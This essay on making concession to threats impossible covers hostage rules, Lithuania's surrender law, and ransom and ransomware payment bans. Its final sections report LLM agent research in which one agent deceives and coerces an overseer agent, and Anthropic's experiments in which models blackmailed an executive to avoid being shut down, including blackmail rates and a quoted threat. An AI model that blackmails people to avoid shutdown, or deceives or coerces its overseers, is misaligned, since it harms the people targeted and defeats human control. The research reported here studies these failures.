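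The results may be mixed partly because both sides often have parliaments to satisfy. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, pointed out that most formal models had allowed only one side to be constrained. In his model, what a negotiator gains from a constraint depends on how tightly the other side is constrained.

These studies measure which side gets better terms in a deal that both sides want. A government that refuses an extortionist may lose a city, which is far worse than losing some trade by refusing a trade deal. Evidence that constraints help negotiators get better terms is therefore only weak evidence that they would deter threats.

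### Police negotiators and captured wardens

When someone takes hostages, police forces have different people negotiate and make decisions. A common maxim is that negotiators don't command and commanders don't negotiate. If a gunman demands a car or a plane, the negotiator can truthfully tell him that she has to ask her superiors. This gains time without an outright refusal, and he can still trust her when the answer is no. The commander makes his decisions without the hostage-taker pleading with him or threatening him.

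The gunman knows there is a commander, so this arrangement delays a concession instead of making it impossible. Delay usually favors the police, who have surrounded the building and can work in shifts, while the gunman gets tired and hungry. Delay works less well against kidnappers the police have not found.

In September 1971 prisoners at Attica, in New York State, took dozens of hostages. Russell Oswald, the head of the state's prisons, negotiated with them in person and accepted 28 of their demands, but not the amnesty they wanted. Observers at the prison begged Governor Nelson Rockefeller to come, and he refused. State police and guards then stormed the prison, and their gunfire killed 29 prisoners and 10 hostages. Staying away spared Rockefeller direct pressure from the prisoners, but it could not deter them from taking hostages because they had already done so.

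A prison warden is a tempting hostage because he can order the gates opened. Many American prison systems therefore have a rule that anyone taken hostage loses all authority, whatever his rank, and that staff must ignore his orders until he is free. California's regulations also forbid staff to let prisoners use hostages to escape. Under these regulations, hostages "will not be recognized for bargaining purposes", and the prison must inform all inmates, visitors and staff of the rule.

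This rule meets several of the conditions for a successful defense. It is in place before anyone plans an escape, the prisoners know about it, and the warden can't cancel it while he is captive. Seizing him should therefore gain the prisoners no more than seizing a junior guard.

But an officer outside still has the key to the gate. Unlike the captive, he is able to concede. He has orders not to, but he may have to watch a colleague die if he obeys them. Prisoners who believe he will lose his nerve still have a reason to take a hostage, although they no longer have a special reason to choose the warden.

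### Laws against surrendering under threat

Some countries have adopted similar rules for their own governments. In the spring of 1940, several small states gave in to much stronger ones with little or no fighting. On April 9, German bombers appeared over Copenhagen, and the Danish government surrendered within hours, fearing for the city. In Norway the same evening, the fascist politician Vidkun Quisling declared himself prime minister on the radio and called off the mobilization. In June, Lithuania's government accepted a Soviet ultimatum overnight, and the Red Army marched in without resistance.

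In each country, soldiers were used to obeying orders from the capital. An invader who could frighten a few ministers into ordering a surrender, or take over a radio station and broadcast the order himself, might avoid a war.

The most thorough attempt to remove this temptation is Lithuania's *Law No VIII-49* (1996), which sets out the basics of national security. Under the text as amended to October 2000, no institution or official may forbid the country's defense "in the event of aggression or other forms of coercion". Any such order is void, and nobody is liable for disobeying it. Parliament has since amended the law, so the current wording may differ.

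Under the same text, commanders must instead order armed resistance immediately, without waiting for a political decision, and their units have plans for repelling an attack. If an official can no longer carry out his defense duties freely, his subordinates take over and their orders become binding. If the lawful institutions cannot act at all, command passes to whatever bodies the nation sets up or recognizes to lead the resistance. Citizens are to resist by all available means, including guerrilla warfare and refusal to work with the occupiers.

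A coerced president can still sign an order to surrender, but the invader also needs the army to obey it. Suppose he sees a 50 percent chance that the government will give in to his threat and, if it does, a 95 percent chance that the army will lay down its arms. He then puts *p*, the chance that his threat brings about a surrender, at about 48 percent. If the law reduces the chance that the army obeys to 10 percent, *p* falls to 5 percent, even though the government is just as likely to give in.

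The penalties described earlier punish the person who concedes, but a minister who fears for a city may accept the punishment. The Lithuanian law takes the unusual approach of freeing from liability everyone who refuses to carry out his concession. An officer who wants to fight therefore doesn't have to fear a court-martial for disobeying an order to surrender.

The condition that triggers the law is less clear than the time on a bank's clock. The phrase "other forms of coercion" could cover a blockade, a cyberattack or a threat against the president's family, and somebody has to judge whether an official is still acting freely. An officer who judges wrongly might start a battle that a lawful government was trying to avoid. An invader might also exploit this confusion by persuading some units that the orders they receive are genuine.

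A neighbor that can't frighten Lithuania into surrender could still try to extort an energy contract, a vote in an international body or the release of a prisoner. The law voids orders that forbid the country's defense, but these concessions need not involve any such order.

An invader prepared to conquer the whole country doesn't need anyone to surrender it. Against him, the law works mainly by making the conquest longer and harder. No one has attacked Lithuania since 1996, but it has also been a NATO member since 2004, so its security is little evidence of the law's effect.

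Sweden sent brochures about war to the public in 1943, 1952, 1961 and 2018 before issuing the current one, according to the Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency's *Download or order the brochure In case of crisis or war*. The 1943 brochure warned that every message to give up resistance was false. The 2018 brochure said, "All information to the effect that resistance is to cease is false". The current brochure, from 2024, says that Sweden will never surrender and that "any suggestion to the contrary is false".

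This makes a broadcast like Quisling's much less useful. It may also make a genuine surrender harder to carry out, since people who remember the brochure will disbelieve the real announcement too. But the brochure is advice, not law, and does not change the government's legal powers. As a commitment, it is closer to a no-concessions policy that the government has repeated for eighty years and would be embarrassed to break.

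Norway's 1949 directives to its officers, which became known as "the poster on the wall", require them to resist an armed attack without waiting for orders, and to keep fighting despite threats of reprisals such as bombing towns. Denmark's standing order of March 1952 similarly requires forces under attack to start fighting at once, without awaiting or seeking orders, even if their commanders haven't heard of a declaration of war. The Danish defense ministry confirmed in January 2026 that the order still applied.

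Under these standing orders, units that receive no instructions must fight. In 1940 an invader could win by cutting telephone lines, because units without instructions might stay in their barracks. A government that remains free and in contact with its forces can presumably still tell them to stop, so against a threat to bomb the capital, the Danish order is a weaker defense than the Lithuanian law.

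### The American ban of 1958 and treaties made under threat

A United States law that bars government funding for surrender plans is easily mistaken for a limit on officials' authority to surrender. *Strategic Surrender*, a 1958 study by the RAND researcher Paul Kecskemeti, described how France, Italy, Germany and Japan had given up in the Second World War. Press reports gave some senators the impression that the government was paying for plans for an American surrender, and the Senate voted 88 to 2 to cut off any such funding.

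The resulting provision, now 50 U.S.C. 3328, forbids using federal money to pay anyone to study or plan when and how the government should surrender the country to a foreign power. It also bars paying the salary of any official who proposes or commissions such a study. It does not forbid surrender itself, so a president facing an ultimatum would have the same powers as before but would be less prepared to use them.

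The ban may express determination, but it doesn't lower *p* by much, because an unprepared government can still concede. It could do harm if the government ever had to give in, because nobody would have planned how to do so on tolerable terms. To copy the Lithuanian approach, Congress would have to address the surrender order and the people who receive it.

International law also denies effect to some coerced agreements. Under Article 51 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by threatening the state's representative. Article 52 voids a treaty obtained by the threat or use of force in violation of the United Nations Charter. In March 1939 the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, faced both kinds of pressure in Berlin. Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague, and toward morning Hácha signed his country over to Germany.

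Hácha's case also shows the limits of such a rule. Hitler wanted the territory, and his troops were already moving, so declaring the document void would not have removed them. The rule matters more if the coercer wants something the target has to keep providing, such as a naval base for thirty years, because he then needs the agreement to last after the immediate threat has passed.

Schelling noted that states have long discouraged activities such as gambling by refusing to enforce related contracts, because people have less reason to make deals they can't rely on. He also saw that this gives great power to anyone who can enforce promises privately, as racketeers did during Prohibition. A state that keeps its army on the border can likewise enforce a void treaty without a court.

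Article 52 applies only to force. The conference that adopted the convention dealt with economic and political coercion only in a separate declaration. The article also does not void a treaty imposed by force that the Charter permits, such as peace terms imposed on a defeated aggressor.

### Software that negotiates for people

Companies have begun to let software agents based on language models bargain and approve requests for them. Such an agent has no family to threaten, and its owner can limit in advance what it is able to do. The owner also has to decide what instructions to give it about threats.

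*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative to the obvious instruction never to give in. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his agent withdraws from a local market. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

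Caring about the burned money is called a *surrogate goal*. Unlike a refusal to yield, it leaves Alice no worse off, so she has less reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't have to estimate how likely she is to threaten him. But if the agent cares equally about both threats, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob may therefore want to make his agent a little less willing to yield to the original threat. If Alice fails to notice this change, it carries some of the risks of binding.

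Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios to test whether agents would respond to a surrogate threat just as they would to an ordinary one. Explaining the idea to the model did not work well. Training it further on examples brought its responses much closer, as did splitting the task into three separate conversations. In the first, the model checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat. In the second, it rewrites the surrogate threat as the ordinary one, and in the third, it answers the rewritten message with no indication that anything has changed. Splitting the task had the fewest side effects on the model's other behavior.

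Alice also has to believe that Bob's agent really has the surrogate goal. If she can't inspect the agent, she is in the same position as the player who met an agent with a secret contract.

Agents without such preparation may already resist some threats. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one language-model agent try to get approval from an overseer agent that checked requests against written rules. The requests concerned a data-protection review, computer code and a research report, and the overseer had grounds to refuse each one. In separate runs, the researchers told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, it had tools that could disrupt the overseer's work or expose a named person to financial or reputational harm, and the overseer could see when it used them.

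Telling the agent to coerce raised the approval rate by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with 19 for telling it to persuade and 31 for telling it to deceive. Coercion had no detectable effect in the data-protection review. The average for coercion is low partly because some models refused to coerce anyone. In runs where the agent tried to coerce and followed its other instructions, the approval rate rose by 15 points, though a further check suggested this figure was too high. All these figures also include the effect of giving the agent several chances, because the comparison runs ended at the overseer's first decision.

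Threats may not have caused even these approvals. Almost all the approvals that followed a threat came at the overseer's first reply or after the other agent had also argued its case. No overseer gave a threat as its reason for approving. When overseers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80 percent of the time and usually added that it had no bearing on the decision. Smith and colleagues suggested that the arguments may have persuaded the overseers, or may have let them give in to the threats without admitting it.

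Coercion had a larger effect when two agents negotiated a meeting time as equals. The coercing agent got its preferred time in 53.5 percent of runs, compared with 2.7 percent when it negotiated fairly. But 44.7 percent of the coercive runs ended without a meeting, which was worse for both sides. The coercive negotiations had a shorter time limit than the others, so some of those failures might have ended in a deal with more time.

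The overseers in these tests could have conceded at any time, because each had a tool for approving requests, but they were unwilling to. Smith and colleagues also thought it unrealistic that an important system would give an agent such power over its own overseer, and the models may have noticed that they were in a test. Real threats, with more at stake, could have a different effect.

Deception is another reason to limit an agent's authority instead of relying on its firmness. An overseer that ignores threats may still approve a dangerous request if someone lies to it convincingly. If it cannot approve such requests at all, neither threats nor lies can make it do so. Someone else then has to handle the legitimate requests, and a coercer who learns who that is can threaten that person instead.

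## What bans on paying ransoms have achieved

By banning ransoms, a government can forbid everyone to pay kidnappers or hackers, much as a firm can forbid its own agent to approve a request. Several governments have tried this, and counts of the crimes and payments that followed make ransom bans better documented than most attempts to make conceding impossible. Nearly all the bans only punish payment, so a family or firm can still pay if the threat is bad enough, but Italy also tried to take away the money they would pay with.

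### Italy's frozen assets

In the 1970s kidnapping for ransom was a regular business in Italy, with a peak of 75 kidnappings in 1977. Gangs kept their victims for months, often in the mountains of Sardinia or Calabria, and some mailed the family part of an ear to hurry the payment.

Italy's Law 82 of March 1991 required the authorities to freeze the property of a kidnapped person, their spouse and any relatives living with them. Judges could extend the freeze to other people whose money might reach the kidnappers. The law also voided insurance policies that covered ransoms and made it a crime to hide a kidnapping from the authorities. It became a crime to help kidnappers collect a ransom as well, except when acting on behalf of a close relative. The law therefore relied more on making families unable to pay than on punishing them.

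Recorded kidnappings dropped below 20 a year in the second half of the 1980s, before the law, then fell to a handful a year in the 1990s and later almost disappeared. If there were about 15 a year just before the law and 5 a year a few years later, only 10 of the total drop of 70 a year from the peak came after the law.

Freezing assets may also have contributed to the earlier decline, because prosecutors in Milan and elsewhere had been doing it on their own initiative since the 1970s. Other explanations are at least as plausible. Police got better at finding hideouts, Parliament lengthened kidnapping sentences, and drug trafficking offered organized crime higher profits without the need to guard a captive. The 1991 law also introduced protection and lighter sentences for criminals who testified against their associates, so informers could have caused the later decline even if freezing assets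 had no effect.

The number of kidnappings is also uncertain. A freeze starts only when prosecutors hear of the kidnapping, so families that wanted to pay had a strong reason to keep quiet while they sold property or borrowed from friends. Some did hide kidnappings or stall the police. If a family paid in secret and the victim came home, the case might never enter the statistics, so the law could have lowered the number of recorded kidnappings without preventing any. Nobody knows how many cases went unrecorded.

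The law also let a judge authorize a payment under police control to help catch the gang. In June 1997 kidnappers seized the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini near Brescia. A police ambush failed that October, and an officer died. The kidnappers cut pieces from Soffiantini's ears, and the authorities eventually let the family pay about five billion lire. He came home in February 1998. Any gang that followed the case could see that enough cruelty to a hostage might get a ransom authorized.

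### Colombia and Nigeria

Colombia's Law 40 of January 1993 banned ransom payments and gave the authorities power over the assets of victims' families. The Constitutional Court struck down the main prohibitions that November. It reasoned that someone who pays to save a life acts out of necessity, and that the state cannot make a family sacrifice one of its members for the fight against crime.

The ban had lasted ten months, too short a time to show whether it deterred anyone. By striking it down, the court assured kidnappers that families would remain able to pay. Recorded kidnappings rose from about a thousand a year to more than three thousand in 2000, but at least part of the increase came from guerrilla groups, which were expanding rapidly and financed themselves partly through kidnapping. By 2006 there were again fewer than a thousand a year. Families could legally pay throughout the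 decline, which owed more to the army and specialized police units than to any restriction on ransoms.

In April 2022 Nigeria's Senate voted for prison sentences of at least fifteen years for anyone who paid a ransom, and news reports have since described payment as illegal. Families have kept paying fairly openly, and courts have rarely, if ever, punished them.

Two later sets of figures agree on this but differ on the amounts. SBM Intelligence, a Nigerian consultancy that collects reported incidents, counted 7,568 people abducted between July 2023 and June 2024 and confirmed about 1 billion naira in ransoms. The National Bureau of Statistics surveyed households about the period between May 2023 and April 2024 and estimated that Nigerians had paid about 2.2 trillion naira, roughly two thousand times as much.

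The survey's total could be far off because it scales up a small number of kidnappings to a country of more than 200 million people. But most families have no reason to tell a newspaper what they paid, especially if paying is a crime. The survey's more useful finding is that 65 percent of households that had suffered a kidnapping paid a ransom, well above the 9.5 percent chance of success that the robber in the earlier calculations needed.

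A ban's deterrent effect on a family depends on the sentence multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so even a fifteen-year sentence barely changes their decision if that chance is near zero. The chance is hard to raise much because judges and juries will always be reluctant to jail parents for buying back their child.

### Studies of hostage-taking by political groups

When militants hold hostages, their government often decides whether to pay the ransom. Most governments that refuse do so under a no-concessions policy. Researchers disagree about whether such policies prevent kidnappings.

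In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016), Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler estimated how concessions affected later kidnappings. They divided countries into three groups by how often the countries conceded. Their statistical model allowed the underlying rate of kidnapping to shift from time to time, to avoid attributing a general wave of kidnappings to ransoms. For 2001 through 2013, they estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 through 2013, the estimate was 26 to 57 percent.

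Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman of New America, a research institute in Washington, came to a different conclusion in 2017. They collected the cases of 1,185 Westerners from 32 countries whom terrorist, militant or pirate groups had captured since 2001. Citizens of countries known for paying ransoms did not seem to be captured at disproportionately high rates.

Brian Jenkins reviewed the American policy for RAND in 2018 and found no persuasive evidence that it had deterred kidnappings of Americans. He pointed out that this does not prove the policy has no effect. The number of kidnappings in a country depends heavily on local conditions, such as whether the police can catch kidnappers, and on how many foreigners live and travel there.

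These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers made different comparisons. Brandt and his coauthors examined whether kidnappings increased after concessions, which is what a government needs to know when deciding whether to give in. The New America team compared countries. Americans and Britons, whose governments refuse to pay ransoms, also work in war zones in large numbers, so refusal could deter kidnappings without the effect showing up in that comparison.

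The New America result may also reflect how kidnappers choose their victims. Gunmen who stop a car on a desert road can often see that the passengers are foreign but learn their nationalities only later. If so, one government's refusal to pay lowers *p* a little for every Western traveler rather than protecting its own citizens in particular, and a ransom paid by another government endangers all of them. This would explain why one study found that concessions encourage kidnapping while the other found no pattern by nationality. A country that refuses alone would also bear all the harm of refusing but get only part of the benefit.

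### What happened to the hostages

In January 2009 gunmen captured four European tourists near the border between Mali and Niger, and al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb later held them. Two were Swiss, one was German and one, Edwin Dyer, was British. The British government refused to make concessions, and the kidnappers killed Dyer at the end of May. The other three came home between April and July, reportedly after ransom payments. Britain's policy of refusing concessions did not keep Dyer from being captured along with the others.

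The Islamic State group held about two dozen Westerners in Syria in 2013 and 2014. Most of the continental Europeans returned after ransom payments that their governments have generally denied making. The group murdered the Americans James Foley, Steven Sotloff and Peter Kassig and the Britons David Haines and Alan Henning. Their governments' refusal to pay may not be the only reason they were killed, since the United States began bombing the group in Iraq in August 2014 and the group filmed the killings for propaganda.

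The New America team found the same difference in a larger sample. Among hostages of jihadist groups, 81 percent of the Europeans went free, compared with 25 percent of the Americans. All the groups in the data together murdered 90 Western hostages, 41 of whom were American.

On these figures, paying leads to fewer losses than refusing, even at the highest estimate above, that concessions increase the number of hostages by 87 percent. Suppose a country that refuses to pay has 100 citizens taken hostage over some period and 25 come home. The other 75 are killed, die or stay in captivity. If the country paid, it would have 187 hostages and get 81 percent of them back, so it would lose about 36. Paying would have to make kidnappings nearly four times as frequent to cause as many losses as refusing.

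This calculation favors paying in several ways. It assumes that the same kidnappers would have treated Americans and Europeans alike if both had paid. It also ignores the suffering of the extra hostages who come home and whatever the kidnappers do with the money. *The New York Times* estimated in 2014 that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had collected at least $125 million in ransoms since 2008. A government could reasonably decide that this money causes more deaths than refusing to pay, but it would then be justifying its policy by what the ransoms fund rather than by the claim that kidnappers leave its citizens alone.

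Officials also warned American relatives of hostages in Syria that paying a terrorist group could be a crime. After the killings, enforcing that threat would have meant punishing grieving parents in public view, and in June 2015 President Obama announced that the government would not prosecute families who paid.

### Ransomware and the first American bans

*Ransomware* is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key. Many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them. Criminal groups commonly supply the software to other criminals for a share of each ransom, so the attackers don't need to be skilled programmers.

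*Showing the Receipts* (2024) lists reported ransom payments of $220 million in 2019, more than $983 million in 2021 and more than $1 billion in 2023. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis put the total for 2025 at about $820 million, the second annual decline in a row, according to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*. Fewer than 30 percent of victims paid, the lowest rate on record.

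Bans can explain very little of this, because few victims were subject to one. American law generally lets private firms pay ransoms (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2024), and by 2024 only a few states, including North Carolina, Florida and Tennessee, had restricted payments by public bodies.

North Carolina was the first state to ban ransom payments by public bodies. Its ban covers state agencies, cities, counties, schools and public universities, and an official told The Record that there are no exceptions (*An inside look into states’ efforts to ban gov’t ransomware payments*, 2022). The law also forbids public bodies to communicate with the attackers, which makes it one of the few real examples of a ban on both communication and payment. However, it does not seem to cover thieves who only copy data and threaten to publish it, because the passage quoted in *Why The North Carolina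 Ransomware Law Won’t Help* applies to attackers who encrypt data and then offer to decrypt it for a ransom.

Since July 1, 2022, Florida has barred state agencies, counties and municipalities from paying or otherwise complying with a ransom demand. Before the ban, legislators had seen several cities pay six-figure ransoms, according to StateScoop's *Time will tell if states’ ransomware payment bans curb threat*. Mondaq's *Florida follows North Carolina in prohibiting state agencies from paying ransoms* notes that the law appears to leave out school districts and universities. It also appears to let officials talk to the attackers, for example to find out what they have stolen or to delay its publication.

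Both laws forbid payment but don't remove the means to pay, since a county still has access to its bank account. Public accounts make it harder for a county to pay secretly than for a kidnapped man's family, but this was already true before the bans. Allan Liska, a ransomware expert at the security firm Recorded Future, told The Record that public bodies were among the victims least likely to pay, because they generally have to report their payments.

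Bans on paying ransoms have so far shown no sign of a large effect. Two years later, the co-chairs of the Ransomware Task Force, a group of experts from industry, government and research institutes, wrote in *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments* (Daniel, Davis and colleagues, 2024) that attacks had not clearly decreased where governments had banned themselves from paying. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they were referring to Florida and North Carolina. The co-chairs did not publish a count of attacks before and after the bans, or a comparison with neighboring states, so they could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

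Such a comparison would be hard to make, because the laws that banned payment in both states also tightened reporting rules. Florida's public bodies must report a ransomware incident within 12 hours, according to Hunton's *Florida enacts law prohibiting state agencies from paying cyber ransoms*. If half of all attacks went unreported before the law and none do now, the recorded number would double even if the actual number stayed the same. If the ban also prevented a third of all attacks, the recorded number would still rise by a third.

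Some critics expected the bans to attract attacks. Brett Callow, a ransomware analyst then at the security firm Emsisoft, argued that gangs would keep attacking states with bans to discourage other states from adopting them. Liska worried that gangs might take the laws as a challenge, and said he was surprised not to have seen more attacks on North Carolina.

Callow's argument would be stronger if there were only one gang. Punishing a state for its ban takes time and earns the attackers nothing, and if it dissuades the next state from passing a ban, every other gang benefits too. A criminal who rents his software and lives on his share of the ransoms has little reason to do this. It is more likely that most attackers do not know about North Carolina's ban.

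### The British plan

On December 3, 2026, the British government announced a much broader ban. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware attacks*, it would prohibit ransom payments by the public sector, including hospitals, councils and schools, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. Medium-sized and large businesses outside the ban would have to report attacks. CNA adds that they would have to do so within 72 hours of discovering an attack and tell the authorities if they paid.

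The measures are not yet law. The Cabinet Office said the government would include them in its National Security Bill, which Parliament has yet to pass, and that Security Minister Dan Jarvis would set out details in a National Cyber Action Plan later in December. Infosecurity Magazine noted that the government had given no timetable. Earlier in 2026, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might*, had taken the ban's absence from the King's Speech, which lists the government's bills, as a sign that the ban was losing momentum.

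The UK plan would extend an existing refusal to spend central government money on ransoms. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) estimated that a ban would apply to about 12,485 public bodies. Because there was no strict definition of infrastructure operators, it assumed that they made up one percent of all private organizations, or 26,668.

The penalties are also unsettled. Help Net Security, citing the BBC, reported that organizations that break the ban would face sanctions including fines, and that the ban would cover payments to attackers who only threaten to publish stolen data. The government's announcement did not explain how it would enforce the ban. The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reports that 44 percent of respondents to its public consultation in early 2025 favored civil penalties and 31 percent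 favored criminal ones, with respondents able to choose both.

A fine is a weak penalty for a public hospital because the hospital would pay it with public money, as it would the ransom, and the manager who decides whether to pay the ransom loses nothing personally. A fine next year may also seem minor to a manager whose doctors cannot read their patients' records. Several respondents therefore wanted penalties for senior managers, while others feared that punishing victims would just discourage them from reporting.

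The ban might come closer to making victims truly unable to pay if brokers refuse to handle the money. Gangs usually demand cryptocurrency, which a council does not hold, so it would need a broker to pay. The Home Office expects most reputable brokers to refuse payments they know are illegal. A broker has more reason to refuse than a hospital does, because it has no patients at risk and could lose its license. By refusing, brokers would play the same part as soldiers under the Lithuanian law on surrender.

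### Whether gangs would notice

Supporters and opponents of the British ban both describe ransomware gangs as opportunistic, meaning that they attack whatever system they can get into. The Home Office argued from this that the ban was unlikely to divert many attacks to organizations outside it. But the government also predicts that the ban will deter attacks on the organizations it covers, such as hospitals, and it won't if gangs choose victims without regard to whether they are allowed to pay.

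In early 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, held a workshop with 38 participants, including security chiefs, insurers, lawyers and officials. Some thought a ban on paying ransoms was unlikely to reduce attacks much, because most attackers are opportunistic and don't specifically target Britain. They also estimated that British organizations make up less than 10% of victims worldwide.

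A rough calculation suggests that the British ban would not change the plans of a gang that attacks at random. If Britain has 5 percent of all victims and the ban covers a tenth of those, it covers one victim in 200. With 28 percent of all victims paying, the ban would at best reduce the share of victims the gang can expect to pay to about 27.9 percent.

But once inside a network, many attackers look around for days or weeks, work out who the victim is and set the ransom accordingly. Academic research cited by the Home Office suggests that gangs weigh the chance of payment against the size of the demand, and ask different victims for different amounts. A ban could therefore affect what a gang does once it discovers that it has broken into a council.

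Whether the gang then leaves depends on how much work remains. If encrypting the systems and negotiating would still take a lot of effort, it may move on when a ban lowers the chance of payment from 20 percent to 2 percent. If its software does nearly everything automatically, it carries on, like the earlier sender of threats that took little effort. The gang can also sell the stolen data to other criminals, which makes the attack worthwhile even if the victim pays nothing.

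Some public bodies already refuse to pay ransoms, but gangs still attack them. The British Library did not pay the gang that attacked it in October 2023, and the gang posted about 600 gigabytes of stolen staff data. In March 2024 another gang posted three terabytes of patient data from NHS Dumfries and Galloway, a regional health board in Scotland. These cases don't show how many other attacks the policy of refusal prevented.

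Nobody has measured whether a ban on ransomware payments shifts attacks to other targets. James Neilson of the security firm OPSWAT told Infosecurity Magazine that gangs would probably turn to organizations outside the ban. A related proposal would have set a threshold by size of organization or ransom. Respondents to the consultation thought gangs would keep their demands below the threshold and attack more often to make up the lost income. This is reasonable, since gangs already consider data-breach fines when they set their demands.

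If Britain adopts the ban, its effect will be hard to measure. Organizations reported 132 ransomware incidents to the data protection regulator in the last quarter of 2022 and 511 two quarters later, though the law on ransoms had not changed. Reports from central and local government, regulators, health and justice bodies averaged only about 86 a year, and chance alone could easily move that number by ten in either direction. Under the planned reporting duty, firms will also disclose many attacks that they now keep quiet. The Home Office admitted that it might not be able to measure even a reduction in payments, because no reliable baseline exists, and it put no monetary value on the ban's benefits.

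Its estimates of the share of British victims who pay range from 11 to 33 percent. The upper figure comes from the National Crime Agency and counts victims who engaged with the criminals, presumably including some who did not pay.

### Hospitals

In June 2024 a ransomware attack disabled Synnovis, a partly NHS-owned company that analyzes blood tests for London hospitals. By late September two hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to the Home Office. When the government published its plans in July 2025, it said an NHS organization had identified a ransomware attack as one of the factors in a patient's death, according to the National Cyber Security Centre's *UK to lead crackdown on cyber criminals with ransomware measures*.

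Respondents to the consultation were almost evenly divided on whether the ban should have exceptions, with 43 percent in favor and 40 percent against. Those in favor mostly had threats to life or national security in mind.

An exception for threats to life would make hospitals the only public bodies that could still pay. Daniel and colleagues warned that attackers would then prefer to target the exempted organizations, and that pressure for further exceptions would grow as governments saw services fail. If organizations had to apply for permission to pay, few would apply, because victims who want to pay usually want the matter over quickly and quietly.

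The same paper predicted that criminals would respond to a ban without exceptions by attacking services the government cannot bear to lose, to test its resolve. If the government gave way once, for example by discreetly paying to rescue a hospital, gangs would know that the ban could be overridden, much as Italian kidnappers could learn from the Soffiantini case.

However, a hospital can give up less by not paying than people expect. In May 2021 ransomware shut down the computers of Ireland's public health service. The government refused to pay, and within a week the gang gave it the decryption key for free, perhaps because the attack had drawn too much attention. Even with the key, restoring the systems took about four months. In 2024 the American payment processor Change Healthcare paid $22 million, yet pharmacies and clinics had trouble for weeks afterward, and a second group demanded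 more money for the same data.

A 2023 industry study cited by the Home Office put the average cost of an attack, excluding the ransom, at $5.06 million for businesses that paid and $5.17 million for those that didn't. Any ransom above $110,000 would therefore have left the payers worse off on average. Victims who paid may have been in deeper trouble to begin with, so the comparison probably makes paying look less useful than it was. Still, if payment restores little, a ban harms victims less. It would also deter fewer attacks, since many victims would have refused to pay anyway.

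For a victim such as a hospital, preparation matters more than the wording of the ban, because good backups make paying much less tempting. Daniel and colleagues proposed 16 steps to complete before any ban, including security standards and a public fund to help victims recover, and expected this work to take several years. The British government has promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized firms, most of which its proposed ban would not cover.

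### Payments the authorities don't see

A victim determined to pay may try to do so through someone else. Liska described how a school might pay through the firm it hires to clean up after the attack, so that its accounts show only that firm's monthly fee. The attackers would then have proof of the banned payment and could threaten to reveal it unless the school paid again. Respondents to the British consultation pointed out that a company with a parent abroad could let the parent pay. The Home Office acknowledged that regulating payments might also lead some victims to use disreputable brokers.

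A small ransom is easier to hide than a large one. Gangs that base their demands on what each victim can afford could therefore respond to a ban by asking for less, and victims might pay. That would reduce the total paid without making attacks less frequent.

Gangs can also get around a ban by attacking suppliers. Synnovis was a supplier to hospitals, and the British government had not decided by July 2025 whether the ban should cover suppliers. In the consultation, 62 percent of respondents wanted to include them. If the government leaves them out, a gang can stop a hospital's blood tests by attacking a company that is still free to pay.

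Gangs know how many victims pay because they receive the money, but officials know only what victims report and what analysts can trace. If a ban leads victims to hide half of all payments from officials, the official payment rate falls by half, but the gangs' estimate of *p* stays the same, and so does their reason to attack. Italian families who dealt with kidnappers without telling prosecutors had the same effect on a smaller scale.

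A ban's effect depends partly on whom it binds. Under Nigeria's law, the hostage's family faces punishment for paying, though it has the most to lose by obeying. Italy's law froze the family's money but relied on the family to report the kidnapping. A ban on ransomware payments can also bind brokers, banks and insurers, who do not suffer if the victim's files stay locked and whose records the authorities can inspect. Such a ban still wouldn't make payment impossible, but gangs would notice that they were receiving less money, even if they didn't know about the law.

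## Whether governments could disable concession to an AI extortionist

An AI extortionist might demand that people leave it running, rather than demand money as a ransomware gang does. Models made that demand in the best-known experiments on AI blackmail, which the American AI company Anthropic published in June 2025. A government can't make such a demand impossible to meet by locking something away, because it can comply by doing nothing.

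### The 2025 blackmail experiments

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* gave 16 models from several companies the role of Alex, a software agent that handled email for a fictional firm and was instructed to serve American interests. The firm's emails revealed that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, would shut Alex down that afternoon and install a system with opposite goals, and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the models to blackmail him, but all except one did so in at least some runs. One message from a Claude model ended, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

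The researchers ran each model 100 times. In another version of the scenario, the models had no assigned goal and the replacement had the same priorities as Alex.

| Model | Replacement with opposite goals | Replacement with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
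| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

None of the models blackmailed anyone when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent.

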